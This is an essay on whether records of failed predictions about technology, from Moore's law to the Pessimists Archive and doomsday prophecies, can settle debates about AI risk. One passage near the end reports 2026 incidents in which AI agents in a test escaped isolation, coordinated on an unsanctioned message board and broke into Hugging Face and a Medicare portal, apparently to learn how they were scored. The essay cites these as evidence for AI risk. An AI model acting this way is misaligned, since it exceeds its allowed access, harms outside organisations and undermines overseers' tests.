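The original Moore's law ended after about ten years, and Moore himself was among the first to predict its end correctly. People gave the same name to the slower trend that followed.

### Always ten years away

The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson argues from the track record most openly. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he compares belief in a coming wall to a conspiracy theory and gives his score on Moore's law as 38 to 0. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Intel's Mark Bohr as saying that the end "is always 10 years away." *Scaling Law Skepticism*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, recalls how many skeptics Moore's law had, then turns to Hooker's criticism of AI scaling laws, which it calls the "new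 law in town."

The best version of the argument explains why skeptics would keep making the same mistake. Engineers can usually see an obstacle years before anyone finds a way around it, so the trend always looks as if it is about to end. James Meindl, an engineer who studied the limits of chips, told SpaceNews that the obstacles five years ahead looked "pretty serious," but that the industry had always needed inventions nobody could predict. AI may be similar, since anyone can list the coming shortages of text, electricity and money but not the inventions that might get around them.

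### Obstacles that chipmakers overcame

Chipmakers print circuits with light, which blurs details much smaller than its wavelength. In the 1980s, according to SiliconIndia's *The triumph of modern lithography*, the industry planned to switch to x-rays for details smaller than one micron, a thousandth of a millimeter. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 microns, though he admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micron.

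Other predictions were about the transistor itself. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* cites a 1995 paper by Meindl that put the minimum length of the channel, which current flows through, at about 100 nanometers. In 1999 the industry warned in its official roadmap of a "Red Brick Wall" of requirements that nobody knew how to meet. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes the 2001 edition, which moved the possible date of the wall from 2005 to as early as 2003.

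| Prediction | Stated reason | What chipmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s: light will not print details below 1 micron | Diffraction blurs them | Used shorter wavelengths and better lenses |
| 1995: conventional optics will not get past 0.18 microns | Lens materials absorb shorter wavelengths | Used lasers with a wavelength of 0.193 microns, and had reached the 0.09-micron generation by about 2004 |
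| 1995: channels cannot be shorter than about 100 nanometers | Electrons would tunnel through an insulating layer thinner than 3 nanometers | Thinned the layer to 1.2 nanometers and put up with some leakage |
| 1999: shrinking could stop by 2005 | No known way to meet several requirements, including low leakage | Stretched the silicon to speed up current, and in 2007 introduced a new insulator based on hafnium |

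All four were wrong about where shrinking would stop, but most came with conditions. Meindl's limit assumed an insulator 3 nanometers thick, and the roadmap said only that the wall *could* block progress. The roadmap was also partly a list of problems for researchers to work on, so counting it as a failed prediction is a little unfair.

Companies also used the forecast as a schedule, so skeptics were predicting the end of a trend that the industry was working to continue. Moore recalls that when companies noticed a new generation of chips arriving every three years, they began aiming for two to get ahead of their competitors.

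### Dennard scaling

One trend did end, at about the time the roadmap had warned of. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors were better in almost every way. The power a transistor uses for switching is

P = C × V² × f,

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how many times it switches each second. Suppose engineers make every dimension smaller by a factor of *k* and also divide the voltage by *k*:

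1. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. Area falls by *k*² and thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*.
2. *V*² falls by *k*².
3. Current has less far to travel, so the transistor can switch *k* times as fast.

The new power is (C/k) × (V²/k²) × (k × f) = P/k². The transistor's area also falls by a factor of *k*², so power per unit of area stays the same. With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs 40% faster without getting hotter.

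Dennard scaling requires the voltage to keep falling, and by the mid-2000s it had nearly stopped. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes how hard it was to go below about one volt. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To work well at a lower supply voltage, it also has to switch on at a lower voltage, and lowering that threshold by about 0.1 volts increases the leakage roughly tenfold. The size of this effect depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it.

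If *V* stays fixed, the new power is (C/k) × V² × (k × f) = P. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so a chip gives off twice as much heat per unit of area after one generation and eight times as much after three. Chipmakers avoided this mainly by no longer raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second.

The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate it would have reached roughly 3,000 gigahertz by 2024. Intel's fastest desktop processor that year ran at 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

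Experts had foreseen this. Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that this leakage would not improve as transistors shrank. In a standard 1995 textbook, Jan Rabaey warned that power was becoming the dominant concern and that "this time there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner." Neither gave a date for the end, but both were right about the cause, so a list of failed predictions would leave them out.

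The hafnium insulator of 2007 solved a different problem: electrons were tunneling through the old insulating layer, which had become only about five atoms thick (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). In Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, Bohr cited the new transistors as evidence against anyone who thought Moore's law had stalled. The new insulator let chipmakers keep shrinking transistors, but the current that flows *along* a transistor when it is off still limited how far they could lower the voltage, and clock speeds did not start doubling again.

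### Several trends with one name

People have used "Moore's law" for several of these trends. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicted that it would end within ten years:

| What "Moore's law" meant | Situation in 2010 | The prediction was |
|---|---|---|
| The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years | Still true | Wrong |
| Clock speed doubles about every two years | False since about 2004 | Right |
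| Power per unit of area stays the same as transistors shrink | False since about 2005 | Right |
| Transistors keep getting cheaper | Still true | Wrong |

The growth in transistor numbers also depends on whether they are counted per chip or per square millimeter. Intel's Prescott processor of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which is a doubling every 1.9 years. But the H100 is about seven times as large, so the number per square millimeter doubled only every 2.8 years.

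Sources disagree about whether the cost of a transistor is still falling. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures showing that it had not fallen since the generation chipmakers introduced around 2011, though Intel had reported falling costs for its own chips after that date. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead when he was defending the price of his company's graphics cards. Within a week the head of Intel, Pat Gelsinger, said that it was alive and well and promised more transistors.

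"AI scaling will end" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that companies will stop increasing the computation they use, that more computation will stop reducing a model's errors in predicting text, or that reducing those errors will stop making the model more useful. A person could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Ray Kurzweil answered such worries in a 2001 essay, before clock speeds stalled. He described the integrated circuits behind Moore's law as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that whenever one technology approached its limits, another replaced it, so the amount of calculation that $1,000 could buy kept growing exponentially. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow flat silicon chips.

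The end of Dennard scaling was a good test of this, because it came after he had published the theory. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip and divided the work among them. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *n* processors, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of a job can be done in parallel (*p* = 0.95), 16 processors do the job about 9 times as fast as one, and no number of them can do it more than 20 times as fast. Parallel chips therefore did little to speed up programs that have to take their steps in order.

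Graphics chips were ideal for neural networks, which mostly need huge numbers of multiplications that can happen at the same time. The chips could already do this because companies had developed them for video games. The cost of computation for AI training still halves roughly every two years, so Kurzweil's prediction has held up well in this field.

His explanation has held up less well. He predicted that molecular circuits would come next, but the successor was an arrangement of ordinary silicon transistors. If any change that keeps computation getting cheaper counts as the next technology, the theory can hardly be proved wrong while the trend continues. It also rests on only four earlier replacements of one technology by another, which he identified in hindsight.

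Brooks gives an example that supports part of the explanation. The Connection Machine, a 1980s computer with up to 65,536 simple processors, failed commercially, which he blames on the rapid improvement of conventional computers. Parallel designs became much more attractive once single processors stopped getting faster so quickly. But nothing guaranteed that a suitable design would exist by then, and AI developers were lucky that demand for better video games had produced one, the graphics processor.

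### How much a record of 38 to 0 is worth

Hutcheson doesn't list his 38 cases, but they can't be 38 independent trials, since a single better machine can prove many predictions wrong at once. The rule of succession gives a 97.5% chance that the next prediction will fail if there were 38 independent failures, but 83% if there were only four, one for each obstacle in the table. Even 83% is too high, because the table leaves out the voltage limit, which chipmakers did not overcome.

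Predictions of the end would have a poor record even if the trend were certain to end. Imagine a trend that lasts exactly 50 years, and a skeptic who predicts every January that it will end within five. The first 45 predictions are wrong and the last five are right. At the start of year 46, all 41 predictions that have come due have failed, yet the new one is correct. Early predictions that a trend will soon end fail even when it eventually does, so a long list of failures cannot show that it will never stop.

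In 1995 Moore used a calculation to show that growth in chip sales had to slow. Sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the existing trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and "everything by the middle of the century." He expected growth to slow soon, and in 2005 sales were only about 0.5% of world output.

The same reasoning applies to AI budgets. They can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever, though we can't infer from this when their growth will slow. Costs, however, can in principle halve any number of times.

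Hutcheson himself has recently raised the possibility of an end. Since 2019 chipmakers have printed some of their finest details with extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the laser light they used before. In *Are there no more wavelengths?*, Hutcheson (2026) writes that a "dark question" emerged at a lithography conference early that year about whether this wavelength was the last. He wrote that if it was, Moore's law would effectively be over.

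### Trends in 53 technologies

Moore's law is famous because it lasted so long, so it is a poor guide to how long trends usually last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a much broader sample. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. To forecast each technology's costs from a past year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes (on a logarithmic scale) and extended that trend for up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

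They expected the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, to grow roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The *τ* term accounts for random shocks, which add up over time. The *τ*²/*m* term accounts for error in the estimated rate of improvement, since even a small mistake there matters more the further ahead one looks. With *m* = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year and 100 for 20 years. The typical error is the square root of the formula's result, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one.

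The actual errors grew in almost exactly this way. For up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for the forecasts to overestimate or underestimate progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data. Using more years of history reduced the errors, so a longer track record was more useful. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the hardest to predict, which is a reason for caution about AI.

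This is good evidence that extending a trend predicts better than assuming it is about to stop, but the sample probably overrepresents steady trends. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They decided which to drop after looking at each technology's whole record, so one that improved and then got worse was more likely to be dropped. Of the 53 they kept, 39 were chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of many chemicals.

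Wright's law, another common forecasting method, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. It does not provide much of an independent check on forecasts from a simple trend over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up with a similar collection of technologies, found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Trend forecasts can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a study of six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than experts, Wright's law or simple trends had predicted.

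Progress also sometimes jumps. AI Impacts searched history for sudden advances and in 2020 reported ten events that had each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which was thousands of times as powerful for its weight as any earlier explosive. Because the group was looking for jumps, its list can't show how common they are, but it does show that a trend can break because progress speeds up.

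### Passenger aircraft

The trend toward faster passenger aircraft stopped. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at almost 600. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 miles an hour, fast enough to orbit the earth. The Boeing 787 cruises at about 560, slightly slower than the 707.

Engineers knew how to go faster, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. It was also so loud that the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. Airlines bought larger and more efficient aircraft instead, and flying kept getting cheaper.

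An engineer who predicted in 1958 that airliners would soon stop getting faster would have been right, even though supersonic airliners were possible and other parts of air travel kept improving. Moore expected something similar for chips. In 1995 he wrote that money would increasingly control the rate of progress, because "we cannot afford" to go as fast as engineers would like. AI training runs could also stop growing because companies don't think larger ones are worth the price, even if they know how to build them.

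## The argument that warnings about new technology were always exaggerated

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every important invention, including electric lights, cars, radio and the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that the fear of AI was another.

His evidence was the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper articles. According to Daily Maverick, the articles predict ruin from typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the most alarming lines highlighted, and those about AI go back to the 1950s. The AI researcher Andrew Ng praised the site for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations," in a post that Pessimists Archive lists among its endorsements. Ng wondered whether today's statements about AI and human extinction would end up there too.

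Ng's phrase points to the problem with using the collection as evidence. If a site gathers alarms about innovations that turned out to be beneficial, every alarm on it will look foolish. In 1604, King James I of England published a pamphlet against the new fashion for tobacco, which he called "dangerous to the lungs." He also despised smoking as a barbarous foreign habit, so for three centuries his pamphlet could have passed for a moral panic. It would not belong on such a site, because tobacco now kills more than 7 million people a year.

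Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. He dismisses the risk of extinction mainly because he thinks AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. That reason doesn't depend on the track record of past warnings.

The historical argument is more persuasive as a claim about how often warnings are wrong. People warn about almost every important technology, partly because alarm sells newspapers and partly because the harms of something new are easier to imagine than its benefits. Most of these warnings prove false or greatly exaggerated. So before looking at the details, one should expect the same of warnings about AI.

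If every important technology sets off a panic, then a panic is equally likely whether the technology is dangerous or safe (a likelihood ratio of 1), so panic about AI is not evidence either way. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that most alarms prove false, and supporting that claim requires counting past alarms and how many of them were false.

The record also contains fewer predictions of the end of the world than people assume. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that "everything from trains to electricity" had once been considered the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after the wires killed a lineman in full view of the street in 1889. Neither group predicted an apocalypse, and the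 New Yorkers were right that the wires were dangerous.

### Coffee

Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander's main reply was that an example somebody went looking for is very weak evidence, which applies to any such story. On Astral Codex Ten, he also tried to work out what people mean by the comparison, since many people who make it are intelligent. He thought that, taken literally, it was like arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

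People who argue that past warnings were exaggerated may mean that most technologies turn out well, but the same argument is made with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They may mean that the world never ends, but those who feared overpopulation expected a great many deaths, not everyone's, and disasters on that scale have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War. Or they may want to remind listeners of all the other false alarms they know about. That could be reasonable, but only if false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored.

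Alexander then noticed the same flaw in an argument he had admired. He had thought Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford was a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. Put unkindly, the argument is that at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. Someone who doubts that she will win the lottery has no reason to doubt it less because another person once won. Like the coffee story, the Rutherford story needs to be backed by a count of similar cases.

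To show how easy it is to make the opposite list, Alexander named dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded gasoline, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War. He picked these by hand too, so they show only that such cases exist.

Leaded gasoline could be listed either as a danger that people ignored or as a warning that came true. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead additive, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in the street. The industry won the argument, and American drivers kept burning leaded gasoline for decades.

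### Attempts to count

Hansen and Tickner made the closest thing to a count of false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that it did not exist.

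| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| Still uncertain | About a third | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted, or the case involved another hazard or a trade-off between risks | Most of the rest | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the measles vaccine and autism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease |

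Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that people ignored, but this conclusion depends largely on how they define a false alarm. They count only warnings that regulators acted on, so they exclude the claim that a vaccine causes autism, even though it is a clear false alarm. Their definition suits their question, which was whether caution leads to needless regulation, but not the question of how often warnings are wrong.

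If about 29 cases were real risks, another 29 were uncertain and four were false alarms, about 26 remain. Of the 33 cases that were either real risks or false alarms, 12% were false alarms. Counting the remaining 26 as false alarms too, which is certainly too many, raises the figure to about half. Some of the uncertain cases may also be reclassified. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

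Even warnings about real risks may have been exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner rightly count acid rain as a real risk, but a warning that it would kill forests everywhere would have been wrong. An American government program found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations, but that most forests were not known to have suffered.

Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticized an earlier version of the study for calling many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected that in some cases the evidence was only a disputed statistical link, or an assumption about how much contaminated soil children would swallow. If he is right, some of the 29 risks classified as real should be classified as uncertain.

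Someone had called each of the 88 cases on the list a false alarm before the study began. The list therefore excludes warnings that everyone accepts, and even perfect grading could not show what share of all warnings prove false.

Lists of ignored dangers have the opposite bias. The first volume of the EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 14 hazards that its editors chose because people had been slow to respond to early warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. In the volume, the first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. Someone judging that warning in 1920 might well have called it a false alarm. When harm takes decades to appear, judging warnings early makes them look less reliable than they are.

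*marcel2's quick takes*, posted on an online forum, complained that nobody had funded a dataset of past warnings about technology, even though skeptics of AI risk kept appealing to that record. Nobody seems to have built one since. Such a dataset would have to start from a source that doesn't depend on how things turned out, such as every warning about a new technology in one newspaper over a century. It would also need a category for technologies that never arrived. Around 2005, for example, some people warned of an arms race in molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom, which they expected within about ten years. They were wrong about the date, but nobody knows whether the machines would have been dangerous.

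marcel2 wanted the dataset to record whether people working on a technology had shared the fear. That might matter a great deal. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. By contrast, many of those who warn about AI are leading AI researchers. But insiders can raise false alarms too. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Within a few years, regulators had relaxed many of the resulting rules because the feared hazards had not appeared.

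### Warnings that came true and no longer seem terrible

The blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that many warnings people now laugh at were correct. Television and the internet did make people worse at reading difficult books. Writing did weaken memory, as Socrates had feared, in that few people now recite long poems by heart. Rulers feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet there. Alexander makes the same point about coffee, the favorite example of a supposedly groundless fear.

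Whether such a warning came true depends on what people feared. Andreessen writes that people have panicked for centuries about machines taking jobs, "and yet, it never happens." He says the world had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before. But algon33 is also right that machines put textile workers out of work. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1830 and about 10,000 in 1860. The weavers were right to fear for their own jobs, even though predictions of permanent mass unemployment were wrong.

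algon33 admits that the warnings got many details wrong and that books, looms and coffeehouses were worth their costs. But he adds that this is a judgment by his own values. People who lived before these changes might think that we had lost something important, and we may not miss it because we never had it.

Readers objected that he, too, had picked examples that suited his case. Some people had warned that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children to Satanism, for example, but Satanism remains a tiny religion. Other readers pointed out that a new law or product may be a symptom of a change already under way, so a warning can correctly predict the change but wrongly blame the law or product for it. Skeptics also accept that some technologies have done harm. They claim that people overestimate the threat from new things, and only a fair sample of past warnings could test that.

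These objections are sound, but the essay is still useful because it shows that a warning can be right about what will happen and wrong about how bad it will be, a distinction lost in a mocking headline. Later generations often adapt and come to prefer the new world. Warnings of extinction are different because there would be no later generation to adapt.

### When people act on a warning

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. "Unless we stop making these chemicals, they will destroy the ozone layer" is a conditional forecast, and once people stop making the chemicals, nobody can test it by waiting. Suppose prevention works nine times in ten. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 90% if the danger is real and 100% if it is imaginary. Avoiding disaster is only about 1.1 times as likely if the alarm was false as if it was true, so it is weak evidence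 of a false alarm. It would be much stronger evidence if nobody had done anything. Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm therefore requires other evidence.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. The amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere later fell, and the ozone layer began to recover. In a 2009 simulation in which CFC use had kept growing, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The mechanism, the early damage and the recovery all suggest that the danger was real and that people prevented it.

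The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers could find out in advance whether this mattered by setting a machine's clock to just before midnight on December 31, 1999, and seeing what broke. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

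Skeptics of the Y2K warnings point out that countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems, because much of those countries' software came from companies that had already repaired it. A few bugs did get through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculate the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These bugs show that the problem was real, but not that planes would have fallen from the sky, as some people feared.

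In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades. Farmers depended on nitrate fertilizer from Chile. Crookes expected the deposits to run out, and he called on chemists to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to turn that nitrogen into ammonia, and a German company opened the first large factory in 1913. Fertilizer made this way now helps feed roughly half the world's population, which is strong evidence that Crookes had identified a real limit. The evidence that his speech prevented a shortage is weaker, because chemists also had commercial and military reasons to solve the problem.

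**Swine flu.** In 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The American government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, even in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine cannot explain why the virus disappeared. This is one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, and the vaccination campaign it prompted led to some deaths.

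The flu case has the best comparison group, but AI may not have one. If one reckless company could cause a global catastrophe, either every country would suffer or none would, so comparing countries would not show whether precautions had mattered. Future historians would have to rely on evidence like the clock tests, such as whether AI systems without safeguards did dangerous things under controlled conditions.

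### The missing extinctions

Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026) reports that a website called the Doomsday Scoreboard had counted 278 failed doomsday predictions, with 15 more pending. The rule of succession would give the next prediction a 99.6% chance of failing, but the record could only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a doomsday that happened. Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that doomsday preachers "may be great at their job" for all we know.

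Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a simple model of this effect. Suppose that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, happens in some period with probability *P*, and that humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets, the eruption happens on 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true risk was 50%. The survivors' record therefore understates the risk by a factor of 5.5, and the error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier.

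Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this into a general warning that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The effect may be modest for disasters that most people would survive. The essay *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* describes a simulation of 100,000 worlds in which disasters killed from 2% to 100% of the population. When the worst disasters also did lasting damage, the average observer underestimated the frequency of the most severe survivable ones by about half. Estimates for milder disasters were much less distorted.

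In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the idea is mistaken. The figure of 5.5 is correct, but it describes how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that *P* is 50%. Real people know how many eruptions they have found and want to estimate *P*. Survivors are rare on dangerous planets, so our survival is evidence that our planet is fairly safe. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the effect of survivors finding fewer eruptions, and that with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good estimate of *P*.

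Suppose every eruption is fatal and the chance of one in each period is either 50% or 1%. The chance of surviving ten periods is about 0.1% in the first case and 90% in the second. If survival counts as evidence, it favors the lower risk by more than 900 to 1, but if it counts for nothing because we could not have observed anything else, it favors neither.

Thomas asks what a Martian would conclude after watching the earth come through all ten periods unharmed. She could have seen it destroyed, so nobody would deny that she had learned the risk was low. If she told us everything she knew, we would have the same facts about the earth. It is hard to see why we should reach a different conclusion just because we live here.

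This seems right, and it means doomsday prophets can't excuse their record. If 278 independent prophecies each had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would fail would be about one in five trillion. But many prophets worked out their dates from scripture, so their failures are mostly evidence against that method.

The record of surviving dangerous technology is also much shorter than the record of surviving natural hazards. According to Thomas, humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that the yearly risk of extinction from *natural* causes is tiny. People have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years. If the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war had been 1% every year, we would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one so far. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI that is better than people at everything, so there is no record of surviving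 it.

### False alarms about AI

AI has its own short history of alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Journalists turned this concern into headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

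OpenAI's warning looks exaggerated when applied to GPT-2, which often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. It was early but correct about language models in general, because spammers and propagandists were using better ones within a few years. OpenAI had not predicted extinction, though people sometimes cite the warning as a failed prediction of it.

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem." He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because new systems come out and "keep not ending the world." Few advocates had predicted that those particular systems would end the world, which weakens the objection. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, and nobody can call that prediction wrong until 2043.

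Critics have a better case against some proposed rules. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls, including outside audits, for a class of models starting at 10²³ arithmetic operations of training. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had used about eight times that amount, and no disaster followed. People take precautions against unlikely dangers too, so proposing a rule is not the same as predicting harm. But a threshold that turns out to be far too low makes the next one less convincing.

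Incidents in 2026 are evidence against this argument. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seems the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, although the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

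In 2023 Andreessen complained that people who feared AI could not say how anyone would know that it was entering a danger zone. Agents that break into other organizations' computers to get better scores are a reasonable answer. Such break-ins are much more likely if the warnings about AI pursuing goals against its developers' wishes are right than if AI is like a toaster. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would take far greater abilities. In October METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.

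## The same AI question placed in different reference classes

Warnings about AI look weak when grouped with newspaper panics about new inventions, and stronger when grouped with scientists' warnings about their own work. They belong in both groups, so anyone who wants a base rate has to choose one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes in which an outcome occurs at different rates, and the rates alone do not show which class to use.

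The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a class can often be narrowed in more than one way. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo where most of the crowd got in without paying. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout, so the class could be narrowed to the Canadians there or to the former Boy Scouts.

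| Class | Attended | Paid | Chance that Alfred paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout, so the narrowest class contains nobody else. Roth and Tolbert's numbers imply that he paid, although they use the example to show that evidence can support several incompatible answers. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Working out how the classes fit together was more useful than picking one of them. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues more generally that two conflicting classes often still support an informative conclusion, even without statistics for their overlap.

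The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that often disagree about which patients will return within 12 weeks. The hospital can check what happened to the patients they disagreed about, and the results will count against at least one model. Nobody can do this for a single event, such as AI transforming the economy.

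### Railways, bridges and a school curriculum

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a high school curriculum in Israel. When the team members wrote down how long the work would take, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert, when asked about similar teams, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but hardly anyone used the curriculum.

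Kahneman distinguishes the inside view, an estimate based on the details of a plan, from the outside view, an estimate based on the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), he and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The curriculum story is only an illustration, since the expert was relying on memory. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

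Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a more rigorous version called reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how their outcomes were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

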